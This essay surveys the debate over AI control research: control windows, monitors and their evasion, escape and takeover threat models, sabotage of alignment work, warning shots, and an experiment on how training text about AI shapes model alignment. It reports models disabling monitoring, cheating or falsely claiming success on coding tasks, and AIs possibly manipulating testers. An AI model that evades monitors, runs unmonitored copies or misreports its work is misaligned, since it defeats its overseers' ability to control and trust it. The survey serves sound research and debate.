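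Wentworth strongly disagreed. He argued that a good lie would contain a subtle mistake that anyone might naturally make, so the AI could repeat it each time. An AI could also give consistent wrong answers without planning to deceive, if it had learned in training that human experts reward a mistaken belief common among them. He thought the problem was harder than asking the same question twice, but did not claim it was very hard to solve. Another participant suggested looking for places where a natural mistake was likely and investigating those more closely.

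This exchange suggests that some work could help against both slop and deliberate sabotage. A method that finds subtle errors is useful whatever their cause. But one that depends on catching the AI being inconsistent or detecting an intent to deceive will not help much if the AI is sincerely wrong.

Another reader argued that control might be necessary even if it was five or ten times less important than dealing with slop. People who rely on AIs for alignment research need work that is both good and free of sabotage, and they do not get a solution if either condition fails. On this view, control and alignment are complements, because solving the slop problem is more useful when scheming AIs cannot ruin the research.

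### How much do early AIs need to solve?

Some defenders of control have a more modest goal than aligning superintelligence. They hope controlled AIs will help build successors that are not superintelligent, but are capable enough to take over all safety research and at least as trustworthy as human researchers. One commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* called this notably easier than solving the hard problems of superintelligence.

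That would make step 2 of Wentworth's story less demanding, because the company would be asking its AI for help with a system not very different from itself. Slop would still be a danger, because the successors would have to do excellent work in a field where excellence is hard to recognise, and an honest AI can be confidently wrong. One commenter found the plan more promising than trying to align superintelligence directly, but was still nervous about people trusting any AI enough to stop monitoring it.

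It also matters how companies use the AIs they control. One reader argued that, without an agreement to pause, companies would use them to speed up the development of superintelligence at least as much as alignment research, so alignment would be no closer to being solved before superintelligence arrives. The reply in defense of control was that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and that control is not meant to be a complete plan.

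Another reply was that control could help alignment research more than other AI research by preventing sabotage. A scheming AI might have more reason to sabotage safety work, and could do so more easily because the results are harder to measure. Others doubted the motive, since a superintelligence might destroy earlier AIs along with humanity, so a scheming AI might want alignment research to succeed. The difficulty of measuring results is the better reason to expect control to favour safety work, because it does not depend on guessing the AI's plans.

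### A narrow control window

Harris accepts the main aim of control research, which is to get alignment work from AIs that would otherwise take over. He questions how much work people could get before control fails.

He illustrated this with a made-up scale of "intelligence points". Suppose a misaligned AI needs 200 points to take over if nobody has done any control research. A reasonable set of safeguards might raise the requirement to 225. The control window, in which only the safeguards prevent a takeover, then runs from 200 to 225.

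The benefit is the amount of alignment research that people complete while the best AIs are within the window. Harris compared this to an integral, the sum of the research done at each capability level from 200 to 225. A wider window would allow more research, and so would a window higher on the scale, where AIs are better researchers.

He expected the window to be narrow because an AI at 200 points is already formidable. To take over the world, an AI would have to escape from its developer, gain power and overcome human resistance, and be inventive enough to do so without specific training. Safeguards that work at 200 points are therefore already working against a very able opponent, and each further improvement has to work against an even more able one.

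The figures of 200 and 225 are illustrative, and nobody knows how much real safeguards would raise the requirement. The scale also leaves out calendar time. If AI capability rose by five points a month, it would cross the 25-point window in five months, but a company that chose to stop at 215 could stay in the window for years. A narrow window matters much less if leading companies wait there, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris hoped they would.

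### Why alignment might last longer

Harris compared the control window with a similar window for alignment, in which alignment methods are good enough to keep an AI from attempting a takeover. He thought additional alignment work would extend that window further, and to more capable AIs. His main reason was that control researchers must defeat an intelligent opponent, while alignment researchers have to deal with training methods and data. Alignment researchers may need better methods as AIs improve, but he expected the difficulty of their work to grow more slowly than the AIs' abilities.

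Harris also thought today's training methods are fairly forgiving. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and then learn from examples of good behaviour. Developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Harris expected it would take a great deal of reinforcement learning to erase the acceptable motives a model had acquired earlier. If he is right, most AIs may still be aligned in the control window, so control would have few schemers to catch.

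Harris says many people hold alignment to a stricter standard than control. They accept that control can be valuable even if it wouldn't work on superintelligence, but dismiss alignment methods that have the same limitation. If controlled AIs can do useful research before superintelligence arrives, so can AIs that are aligned well enough for that stage. An aligned AI would also try its best, whereas a controlled one might avoid open sabotage but still produce low-quality work.

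Harris considered several reasons why control might last longer than he expected. More capable monitors could help, but they might collude with the AI they were monitoring, and developers would need to know which of the stronger models to trust. He found limiting an AI's permissions more promising, because it relies less on outwitting the AI in the moment. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AIs would be better at inventing control methods than alignment methods, but he was too unsure to put much weight on this.

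One reader reversed Harris's main comparison. Training is a powerful search for ways to score well, and developers cannot specify good behaviour perfectly, so training a model to appear aligned may produce one that earns high scores for the wrong reasons. If developers keep a detection method out of training, they avoid that pressure and have to deal only with the model's own attempts to deceive it. The reader thought this was the easier problem, and expected control to keep working longer than alignment if alignment did not come easily. Harris had anticipated the comparison between training and an opponent, and thought people overstated it.

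Neither man had a measurement to settle the matter. Harris's argument is strong if the motives that models learn from human writing survive later training, but the reader's is strong if prolonged reinforcement learning replaces them with a habit of scoring well.

### Where the window opens, and how wide it is

Harris begins the control window when an AI could take over the world. The reader who said that control could keep early schemers from misdirecting alignment research thought this was too late. An AI could also set up unmonitored copies of itself before reaching 200 points. If control prevented this, later AIs might have fewer opportunities to escape.

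This is a serious problem for the argument based on the window's width. An AI at 180 points could do lasting damage without being able to take over, and preventing that damage would count for nothing on Harris's scale. The reply also supports Shlegeris's answer to Wentworth, because both include the claim that early scheming can make later stages more dangerous.

Control may be useful even earlier, before AIs have long-term goals. Another commenter used invented figures to describe a model that cheats in 10% of difficult cases that people cannot easily oversee, such as some alignment experiments. If monitoring and other checks reduced this to 2%, the research would be more reliable, even if no AI was scheming or attempting a takeover.

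A third commenter thought Harris had underestimated how far control could raise the upper end of the window. The commenter saw the greatest danger in AIs running inside the company unmonitored, because they could then develop more coherent goals, plan for a long time and find many ways to sabotage later work. Preventing unmonitored use would make a takeover much harder, so an AI might need far more than 225 points to succeed.

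Harris asked why blocking it should be any easier than stopping other attacks, given that clever AIs could collude or fool weaker monitors. The commenter conceded that it was not especially easy, but argued that control is powerful in general because developers can deny AIs the chance to think in secret and can examine or block suspicious actions. This argument gives a reason to hope for a wider window but does not show how much wider, and it depends on the monitoring that Harris expects a very capable AI to defeat.

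The same commenter agreed with Harris that alignment work for AIs in this range of capability was tractable and deserved many more people than control, but would have chosen a lower ratio than the eight to one Harris preferred.

### Using control without relying on it

Developers can also adopt control measures without making control a research priority. *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, an essay on alignment researcher Jan Leike's blog, distinguishes two reasons for using control. The first is to add a safeguard in case a model is less aligned than its developers believe. The essay supports this use because monitoring is cheap and has almost no disadvantages. The second is to make it safe to use models that developers know are insufficiently aligned. The essay argues that control is unlikely to do this reliably.

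Developers may not be able to measure a model's ability to defeat its safeguards accurately. A red team may miss some attacks, which Greenblatt and Shlegeris also allowed for, and it may fail to get the model to perform at its best. The second problem is especially likely with research sabotage, where success is hard to define. Developers might then greatly overestimate how much protection the safeguards add.

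A reader of the essay suggested testing safeguards against a model with unrealistic advantages, such as full knowledge of the defenders' plans. If the safeguards still held, developers could be more confident in them. The reader agreed that control was a temporary measure, but expected companies to keep racing whether or not anyone had solved alignment. People would then need useful work from imperfectly aligned AIs, and the essay's preference for trustworthy AIs would not help if none were ready.

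The essay also claimed that control was adding little value at the time, because developers did not yet face much risk from misalignment. This claim is harder to defend now. Harris has since described a pattern in which OpenAI's agents turned off misalignment monitoring while working on code that runs other models. The agents were not disabling their own monitoring, and this is not evidence of scheming, but it suggests that safeguards are already of some use.

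### Which alignment research?

Harris and Wentworth would send a new alignment researcher to different projects. Harris wants more work on methods that keep the next few generations of AI safe enough to use. Wentworth thinks most such work will not carry over to much stronger systems and leaves company teams unprepared to judge a plan for aligning superintelligence. His argument for moving researchers out of control work could therefore also apply to much of the work Harris recommends.

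Recent progress gives Harris's view some support. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* described researchers who had become more optimistic because models learn a good deal about human values from text, and because gradual improvement gives developers a chance to correct mistakes. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% even if alignment made no further progress. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

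Garriga-Alonso's decision also shows that optimism about alignment is not always a reason to put more people into it, because another researcher adds little if existing methods will be enough. Harris's case is strongest if those methods work well enough to build on but would fail on the next generations of AI without further effort.

Good behaviour in current models is also limited evidence about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future models. Wentworth and Harris could both accept this, but Wentworth would expect present methods to fail when AI changes, while Harris would want more people extending those methods before then.

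By late 2026 safety researchers were openly arguing about the value of this kind of alignment work. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, summarised one side as doubting that the techniques would work on superintelligence. The other side hoped they would at least let people safely use AIs a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and then use those AIs to speed up alignment research. This argument closely resembles the case for control, and Wentworth's objection applies to it too, because those AIs could be well-meaning and still produce slop.

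## The case that control research makes matters worse

Wentworth and Harris doubt how much good control can do, and other critics suspect that it does harm. These critics argue that control research could speed up AI development, prevent the incidents that would have pushed governments to act, and make AIs hostile to the people who use them. Even if no alignment researcher switched to control, any of these effects could hurt alignment work by leaving less time for it or making AIs harder to align.

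### Making untrustworthy AI useful

Xu urged alignment researchers to consider switching to control, which he said was meant to keep people safe from misaligned AIs while letting them use those AIs for "economically productive tasks". He counted safety research among the most important of these tasks. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, replied that this usefulness is itself dangerous, because if companies can profit from AIs they do not trust, they will race harder to build them, and everyone will lose more from a pause.

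Dai expected the situation to become more fragile over time. People would use controlled AIs to find ways of controlling more capable ones, and end up trying to restrain ever more intelligent systems that nobody had aligned. He had a similar objection to alignment methods that work only on weaker AIs, but he considered control worse because he thought researchers might at least learn something about the harder problem from those methods.

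Greenblatt replied that the control research he wanted more of was unlikely to have much commercial value. To do serious harm by speeding up the AI race, he thought, it would have to bring powerful AI forward a lot, for example by six months when it was otherwise five years away. He guessed that if all the people who might work on control tried to make AI more capable instead, they might speed up progress by 5%. Over five years, that is about three months, only half the speedup in his example, even though they would be speeding up AI on purpose.

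This comparison covers only the researchers' own labour. Dai worried about what companies would do with the results, and a small team could have a large effect if its safeguards let a company sell a product it would otherwise have withheld. Greenblatt accepted that this could happen if a company's AIs were so obviously scheming that nobody could use them productively without control. But he thought a scheming AI would normally prefer to pass the company's tests, so it would scheme this openly only if it made a mistake or had unusual preferences.

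The strength of Dai's argument therefore depends on what companies would do without control. A company that believes its model is aligned will sell it anyway, so safeguards will hardly change the pace of development. But a company that knows its model is scheming might stop if it had no control measures, and having them gives it a way to carry on.

In the discussion of *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, a March 2025 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, one reader thought OpenAI wanted to keep the option of continuing to use models internally that it knew were misaligned. The reader pointed to an OpenAI statement about restricting where and to whom it deploys risky models. Most people would take the statement to be about human misuse, but the reader thought OpenAI also meant it to cover this internal use.

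### What people would do with controlled AIs

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, complained that people who took up control rarely worked out how controlled AIs would help bring about a global moratorium or solve the hard parts of alignment. He mostly saw them come up with "cool additional commercial applications of AI", which he expected to make matters worse. He thought people could make progress on using controlled AIs for a moratorium and for alignment, but feared they would not do so by default.

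In October 2024, when Redwood had already been promoting control for most of a year, another participant asked Shlegeris whether he or Greenblatt had written down what a controlled AI could usefully do towards such goals. One of the two replied that their answer was "ok but not amazing" and that they still needed to write it up.

Habryka and Greenblatt had discussed the problem at greater length that March, in the written dialogue *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*. Habryka feared that control researchers would come to want more capable AI. They judge their success partly by how much useful work they get from an AI, and they will get more from a more capable one. A more capable AI would also give them better evidence about scheming. He was wary of any plan to build powerful AIs first and decide what to do with them later.

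He also thought AIs would find it easier to automate research on AI capabilities than research on alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is ten years away at the normal pace of research, and learning to align it would take six. If controlled AIs make capabilities research ten times faster and alignment research three times faster, superintelligence arrives after one year, with only three years' worth of alignment research done. Without the AIs, people would have finished the alignment research four years before superintelligence arrived.

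Greenblatt said this was no reason for a company to avoid using control, but he agreed that it could make control *research* harmful on balance. He therefore distinguished between kinds of research. Research on preventing an AI from escaping does not obviously help anyone build a more capable one. Research that simply makes AIs more useful is worth less than it seems, because it also speeds up capabilities. Research on getting useful work out of hostile AIs seemed good to him, as long as the methods did not also make ordinary AIs more useful.

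He added that scheming AIs might want capabilities research to outpace safety research. Suppose the AIs in the example secretly sabotaged alignment research, so that it went no faster than before. People would then have only one year's worth of alignment research when superintelligence arrived. Control that prevented the sabotage would give them three years' worth, which is still less than the six they need. In this example, control helps if companies were going to use the AIs anyway, but does harm if it is the reason they use them.

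### Pausing now or pausing later

Greenblatt disagreed that control would necessarily make a pause harder. He told Dai that control could buy time by making it easier for developers to stall and by helping people understand the risks. He conceded that a pause just before the most dangerous AIs are built would be harder to coordinate than one today, since more companies would be close to building them and would have more to gain. But he said the case for pausing might be "radically easier" to make by then.

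In the dialogue he described one way a pause might happen. A developer could work with governments and use the great advantage its AIs gave them to prevent anyone from building more powerful AIs for a long time. The same AIs might help demonstrate misalignment to sceptics. Habryka thought the people with the earliest access to such AIs would have strong incentives to resist a slowdown and might use the AIs to defeat one. He doubted that control would buy much time unless people became much better at coordinating.

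The two men agreed more about what would be ideal. Greenblatt guessed that immediately restricting the growth of AI systems would be better, if that was politically viable. He worked on control partly because he thought such restrictions might not be viable.

Greenblatt also leaned towards improving the tests of safeguards over improving the safeguards themselves, so that outsiders could see when control was failing and criticise a company that carried on regardless. This also answers part of Dai's objection, because a company can use a new safeguard to deploy a doubtful model, whereas a more demanding test may give it a reason to stop.

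### The incidents that control prevents

Kulveit, who leads an alignment research group at Charles University in Prague, thought that control research probably drew some resources away from alignment. He was more concerned about its effect on warning shots.

He argued that control makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well, and that if alignment is failing, control will mostly stop AIs whose takeover attempts would have failed anyway. The world already has many ways of resisting a takeover by a single agent, which is why it is hard to overthrow, for example, the Chinese government. An uncontrolled AI would probably run into that resistance after doing enough damage to alarm people. With control, the remaining incidents would be minor ones that change nothing and takeovers by AIs that can defeat both the safeguards and the rest of society.

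He later added that AIs probably find it much harder to seek power secretly than openly, and that even quite clever ones may make mistakes. Without control, people could see afterwards what an AI had done, whereas the attempts to seek power that got past control would be stealthier and come from more intelligent AIs. He preferred any public incidents to involve less capable systems.

Greenblatt called this "a live concern" but doubted that it made control harmful overall. He expected companies that look for misbehaviour to find more evidence of it than companies that do not. He thought it would be surprising if the best way to collect evidence was to let AIs succeed at large-scale misbehaviour and hope for a strong reaction.

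Greenblatt asked Kulveit for examples of incidents that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response, and that carried little risk of an existential catastrophe. The clearest case Greenblatt could think of was a fairly weak AI that escapes and gains some influence but has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. Its best strategy would also have to cause obvious damage. He found this unlikely because he expected an AI to avoid causing such damage until it had a plausible chance of taking over.

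A capable schemer could act more quietly by running unmonitored copies of itself inside the company, sabotaging research or manipulating people. Greenblatt thought outsiders had no chance of detecting these, so only the company could catch them. Only an escape might provoke a much stronger reaction if people discovered it late, and he thought even that could well go unnoticed.

Kulveit deeply distrusted this method of listing possible failures and considering each in turn. He expected stranger events, and gave the example of Sydney, the erratic character Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Sydney frightened people outside the AI companies, and some of them campaigned to free it. He guessed that proper control measures would have prevented all of this. Greenblatt did not expect many more such incidents and did not think Sydney had done much to motivate a response.

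### When a warning is worth the risk

Invented numbers can illustrate how the two positions differ. Suppose a misaligned AI is about to act, and later AIs will bring a 30% risk of catastrophe if nothing changes. A public incident would frighten people into reducing that later risk to 20%. If the company catches the AI and keeps fairly quiet, the later risk falls only to 28%. Perfect control therefore leaves a total risk of 28%, which can be compared with three possibilities without control.

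| Without control | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 5% chance of takeover, otherwise a public incident | 24% |
| 15% chance of takeover, otherwise a public incident | 32% |
| 5% chance of takeover, otherwise the public notices only half the time | 29% |

Control makes things worse in the first row, which is closest to what Kulveit expects. It makes things better in the second row, where society is less able to stop the AI, and slightly better in the third, where some of the damage is invisible, as Greenblatt expects. The table leaves out the harm a public incident would do to people and any lasting damage from sabotage that nobody notices.

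In his reply to Dai, Greenblatt had already pointed out the difficulty of relying on the first row. He asked how anyone could know in advance whether they would get a frightening incident or a full takeover. Scheming AIs would presumably try not to give useful warnings.

### Who sees the evidence

When Greenblatt wrote that "we" would catch an AI, he meant the company that built it. Kulveit thought it mattered a great deal whether the public or a company's safety team had the evidence. He expected companies to play down what they found and issue vague statements that their safety systems had worked as designed, because the details could threaten the company's survival. He compared this with aviation, where insiders knew about many dangers but governments imposed common rules only after fatal accidents.

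Kulveit did not expect an AI company to do anything as drastic as shutting down if it caught its new model launching an unmonitored copy or sabotaging work. Shlegeris has similar doubts, and Habryka thought that even clear examples of scheming would not lead to drastic regulation. The evidence would be hard to make conclusive, and companies would still have strong commercial reasons to continue.

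The AIs might also influence the people responsible for reporting on them. Kulveit thought employees could have long, meaningful conversations about alignment with their company's AIs, and that ordinary control schemes would miss how this influenced them. He suggested that the more important line of defence might be between AI companies and the rest of the world. In the dialogue with Greenblatt, Habryka had similarly feared that an AI might divide the staff by persuading its testers that inspecting it violated its privacy or dignity.

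Greenblatt took this seriously, but he thought an AI with roughly human powers of persuasion would find it hard to manipulate people consistently if the company was watching for manipulation. A company could regularly send its staff messages from an AI that they ought to report, and check whether they did. He admitted that designing such checks might be easier than getting an institution to adopt them.

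Kulveit's strongest point here is more about secrecy than control. If companies had to give outsiders convincing evidence of what they caught, a catch might change policy almost as much as a public incident would. In the example above, control would be better in every row if a well-publicised catch reduced the later risk to 23%. A company that did no monitoring might have nothing to disclose.

The two men also disagreed about how incidents would grow. Kulveit expected a fairly smooth range, from small accidents to catastrophes. Greenblatt was thinking more about rapid AI progress and did not expect public accidents, especially fatal ones, until it was too late to respond. Public incidents in 2026 have since made the broader version of that forecast harder to defend. Another participant thought the response would jump suddenly once large numbers of people lost their jobs, but that by then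 either AI would be sufficiently aligned or people would have lost most of their influence over the outcome.

### Letting bad things happen

One reader objected that it seemed "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit replied that he was not asking anyone to create warning shots. He compared control to a dam that holds back one-, five- and ten-year floods but is too small for a fifty-year flood. People who feel safe may build houses by the river, and the large flood then does more damage than it would have without the dam. The reader answered that refusing to build the dam means withholding help from people who already live by the river because others may make a mistake later.

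The commenter also asked why, if an AI's escape would usefully alarm people, we shouldn't get the same benefit sooner by releasing a highly capable AI with open weights, which means publishing its learned parameters so that anyone can run it. The commenter thought this would kill many people and make it almost impossible to slow AI development, since anyone could use the AI to automate AI research. Someone who rejects open release for these reasons has good reason to want control over AIs of that ability, even if they would welcome incidents involving weaker ones.

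Greenblatt disliked arguments for letting bad things happen because the results will be good. But he had some sympathy for researchers who avoid work on preventing human misuse, or harms well short of an AI takeover, because they don't want to prevent incidents that could serve as warnings. He thought companies still had a duty to reduce those harms and to be open about the risks they were imposing.

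That concession suggests that Kulveit's argument is most persuasive when the AI is too weak to take over, because incidents are most likely to be survivable then. Yet some of Harris's critics wanted control at that stage, to keep early schemers from corrupting alignment research or leaving unmonitored copies of themselves behind. Both are hard to see from outside, so public accidents would provide little warning about either.

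### Turning AIs into enemies

Control might also make an AI more likely to be misaligned in the first place, a possibility Harris raised in his case for alignment research. Language models learn to play characters from the text they are trained on, so a company that treats its models as enemies may teach them to act like enemies.

One of his readers described how this could happen over two generations of AI. Companies treat their present models as untrusted adversaries, and written accounts of this end up in the next models' training text. Those models learn to associate being an AI assistant with being an adversary, and they act as adversaries if they later get a chance to act against humanity.

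Harris noted that this argument is a reason not to use control at all. If companies will use control anyway, the argument has little bearing on whether one more researcher should study it. He did not find the argument convincing enough to recommend giving up control. Another reader pointed out that if the effect is real and large, people should give up control now, before they do more damage.

In the dialogue, Habryka described a more direct way for control to produce a dangerous AI. If an AI keeps trying to escape and its developers keep catching it, they will train it to stop so that it does useful work. Habryka thought this training would probably also teach the AI to deceive people more effectively, especially if some of its attempts had nearly succeeded. After enough rounds, the developers would have a very competent schemer.

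Greenblatt doubted that this mattered much, because developers can use the attempts they catch to train a separate monitor instead of the AI itself, at least until the monitor is much better. If they do train the AI on those attempts, he thought it might acquire a mixture of better goals, more general caution, and knowledge of what its developers can detect. Neither man knew how large each effect would be. Greenblatt added that developers can assume in a control evaluation that the AI is already practised at evading safeguards, although this leaves a smaller margin of safety.

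### Experiments on what AIs read about AI

The internet contains a lot of speculation that AI will be hard to align. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that a model might learn from this text that powerful AIs tend to be misaligned, and then behave that way. The paper cites an experiment in which training a model on documents *about* reward hacking (getting high scores by cheating) made the model more likely to do it. It suggests removing "AI doom" material from training text, but notes that this might make the AI less capable.

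*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this more directly by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch, varying the training text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines and similar characters, which cut about 9% of the main training text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving badly (for one version) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations. These documents included mock research papers, news articles and science fiction.

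The researchers then asked each model what it would do in thousands of situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In a typical example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The team based one set of questions on articles, and the invented documents covered similar situations. It based a second set on textbooks and wrote no documents for that set, to see whether the effects carried over.

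| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about AI clearly affected the model's answers. But adding millions of documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points on the article questions, and not at all on the textbook questions. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

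The harmful effect also disappeared after the standard further training that turns a language model into an assistant. After that training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. But they also report that some other ways of adding the documents left the finished model more misaligned.

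The benefit of the positive documents lasted. When the researchers instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

These results are only indirect evidence about control, because the documents described AIs behaving badly rather than people guarding against them. Writing about control research almost certainly makes up much less than 1% of a model's training data, so its effect could be even smaller. The models were also small by current standards. The questions measured how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, and a model could learn to choose the right answer without being safe when it has real power.

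Still, the experiment suggests that developers can remedy this by adding examples of AIs behaving well to the training data, without removing anything about misalignment or control. Tice and colleagues found that doing so reduced average performance on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points. They got most of the benefit by adding the examples only in the last tenth of the initial training, so a developer would not have to start over.

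### Candour as a cheaper remedy

In another reply to Harris, a commenter argued that a useful AI should not be so easy to corrupt. Developers shape an assistant's behaviour fairly directly in training, and an assistant that turned hostile after reading about safeguards would be too fragile to rely on. The commenter thought any resulting misalignment would probably be cartoonish role-play and not very dangerous, but acknowledged that AIs that keep learning while they work might be different.

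Harris was less sure, because an AI might take on the role of a superintelligent schemer trying to break free, and a system that plays that role convincingly could be dangerous whatever its "real" motives are. The reader who had described the two-generation story added that it could happen even if the model isn't fragile, because training on accounts of control could make the adversarial role a stable part of the assistant's character.

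The same commenter argued that even if the effect was real, developers had much less drastic options than abandoning control. They could be honest with their AIs about how likely they thought it was that a given model was misaligned. A model would then learn that people were taking precautions because they were uncertain, not because they had decided it was an enemy. Harris tended to agree, though he could still imagine an AI feeling disrespected in a way that turned out very badly.

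Developers can be candid with a model about some control methods more easily than others. They can openly monitor it and restrict what it is allowed to do, but they learn little from a staged opportunity to misbehave if the model knows it is staged. Banks have a similar problem with their staff, so they tell employees that there will be spot checks without saying when. AI developers could likewise tell a model that they run staged tests, and why, without revealing which situations are staged.

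Harris's reader hoped for more than honesty, and suggested designing safeguards that models would accept after careful thought. This might make AIs more cooperative with the people running them, but those people would still need to check, because a scheming AI could also say it accepted the safeguards.

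## Whether AIs with unknown goals can do useful alignment research

Control helps alignment most directly if people can use controlled AIs for alignment research and trust the results. The AIs might sabotage the research, or they might unintentionally produce misleading slop. Some of the research may also depend on questions whose answers nobody knows how to check, so people could not tell good work from bad even if every AI were sincere. Safeguards against a hostile AI address only sabotage, so much of the dispute is about how much alignment research people can check.

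### What people would need to delegate

In his reply to Xu, which also discussed the AI race, Dai accepted that controlled AIs could help with the parts of alignment that are easy to verify, but he expected the philosophically confusing, hard-to-verify parts to hold everything up. Anyone who relies on untrusted AIs to solve alignment is betting that it has no such parts, and Dai asked how they could know that. He suspected that some researchers would press on because they do not feel confused about philosophy. He also feared that the AIs would persuade some people to trust alignment work that they shouldn't.

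Greenblatt thought that a lot of helpful work could be done without first solving philosophical problems, and he doubted that evaluation is as hard as Dai believed. Like other defenders of control, he was aiming for trustworthy AI successors rather than a full solution to superintelligence. He wanted these successors to outperform top human experts in every relevant field, including philosophy, and to be aligned well enough for people to defer to them on questions such as how to handle risks from later AIs.

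He thought it would be difficult but not impossible to reach this target with about 95% confidence, using mostly empirical methods and huge amounts of AI labour. Researchers would try their techniques on large numbers of deliberately flawed models, study roughly what goes on inside AIs, and test them on conceptual questions whose answers people already know. He admitted that 95% was an unreasonably low standard for a decision this important, but he thought the same work could cut the risk to perhaps a quarter even if it fell short of 95%.

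Xu hoped to leave the confusing questions to a "long reflection", a period in which humanity thinks carefully before doing anything irreversible. He wanted to use control to help produce AIs that would keep humanity's options open until then. This would give people longer to answer Dai's questions, but they would still have to judge whether they could trust those AIs to keep the options open.

How long alignment research takes could depend heavily on the work that nobody can check. To use invented numbers, suppose alignment needs ten years of research at the normal pace, eight of them on checkable work, and AIs do the checkable work 30 times faster. The eight years shrink to about three months, but the other two years remain, so the project takes about two years and three months. If Greenblatt's more modest target requires only six months of uncheckable work, the project takes about nine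 months. Redwood thought uncontrollable AI could arrive six months to a year after the first useful AI, so the nine-month project might finish just in time, but the longer one would probably finish too late.

### Sorting research by how people judge it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a goal similar to Greenblatt's in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He wants AIs that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, though people might still supervise them. He argues that building such AIs is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build these AIs and then have much faster help with the rest.

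People can judge research by examining the work itself or by considering how it was produced. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that the employee deliberately hid. The review is still good enough if the manager has sound reasons to think the employee is honest. Scientists routinely rely on such trust, because they can usually assume that a colleague is trying to do good work. They have less reason to assume this of an AI, so they have to examine its output more carefully.

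How well people can judge research depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith considers "number go up" research, which aims to improve a score, the easiest to judge. "Normal science" is harder because people have to interpret experiments and choose between hypotheses, but they can test their ideas against new data or check them with mathematics. He thinks humanity has a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker one with what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. His main examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting. He defines the category by how people check the work, so it excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, whose predictions physicists could test.

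Much alignment research is normal science by this definition, and it has some advantages over biology or physics because researchers can run experiments on AI models at computer speed and look inside the models. Other alignment research is conceptual. It includes identifying dangers that have not yet appeared, criticising methods that nobody can yet test, and judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe.

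Carlsmith agrees with Dai that the path to safe superintelligence will probably require conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build trustworthy AI researchers without major conceptual advances. They could then use AIs to do a vast amount of empirical research on how to judge conceptual work. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce those results with the AI's help. Or they could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance helped readers find them.

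This could plausibly reduce the part of the work that cannot be checked, but it cannot eliminate that part, because someone still has to make a conceptual judgment about whether a method that worked on string theory will also work on a question about superintelligence.

A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* gave reasons for Habryka's fear that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity the economy produces, and they can try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on human judgement, which may be wrong. If the reader is right, extra effort on automating alignment research will not remove the gap, and people will also need to slow capabilities research down. Carlsmith thinks slowing down is very important even if the automation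 succeeds, because doing the alignment work frantically while AI capabilities were exploding would be extremely dangerous.

### Mistakes that survive review

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute describe how the plan could fail without any scheming. The research looks convincing, people conclude that the next AI is safe, and they are wrong. The paper sets aside sabotage and the case in which researchers fail and know it.

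Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in AI research to be harder to find. Like Wentworth, they worry that training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. AIs may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers would not think to look for them. And AIs can produce so much research that people will feel pressure to review it quickly.

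AI models already make false claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch these cases fairly easily because they know the tasks are impossible. They wouldn't know in advance whether a new method will keep a superintelligence honest, so a false claim that it will would be harder to catch.

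Even correct papers can mislead readers who wrongly treat them as independent evidence. Suppose a team thinks a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, and the papers provide no evidence if the theory is false. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. AI-written papers are especially likely to share such weaknesses, since copies of one model may have written all of them.

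Most sciences recover from errors like these because later experiments expose them. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and the mistake did little harm before they abandoned it. In alignment, researchers may not discover a mistake until they have released a misaligned AI. Like Wentworth's argument about slop, this counts against any approach that relies on delegating alignment research to AIs, not specifically against control.

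### What AI researchers achieved on measurable problems

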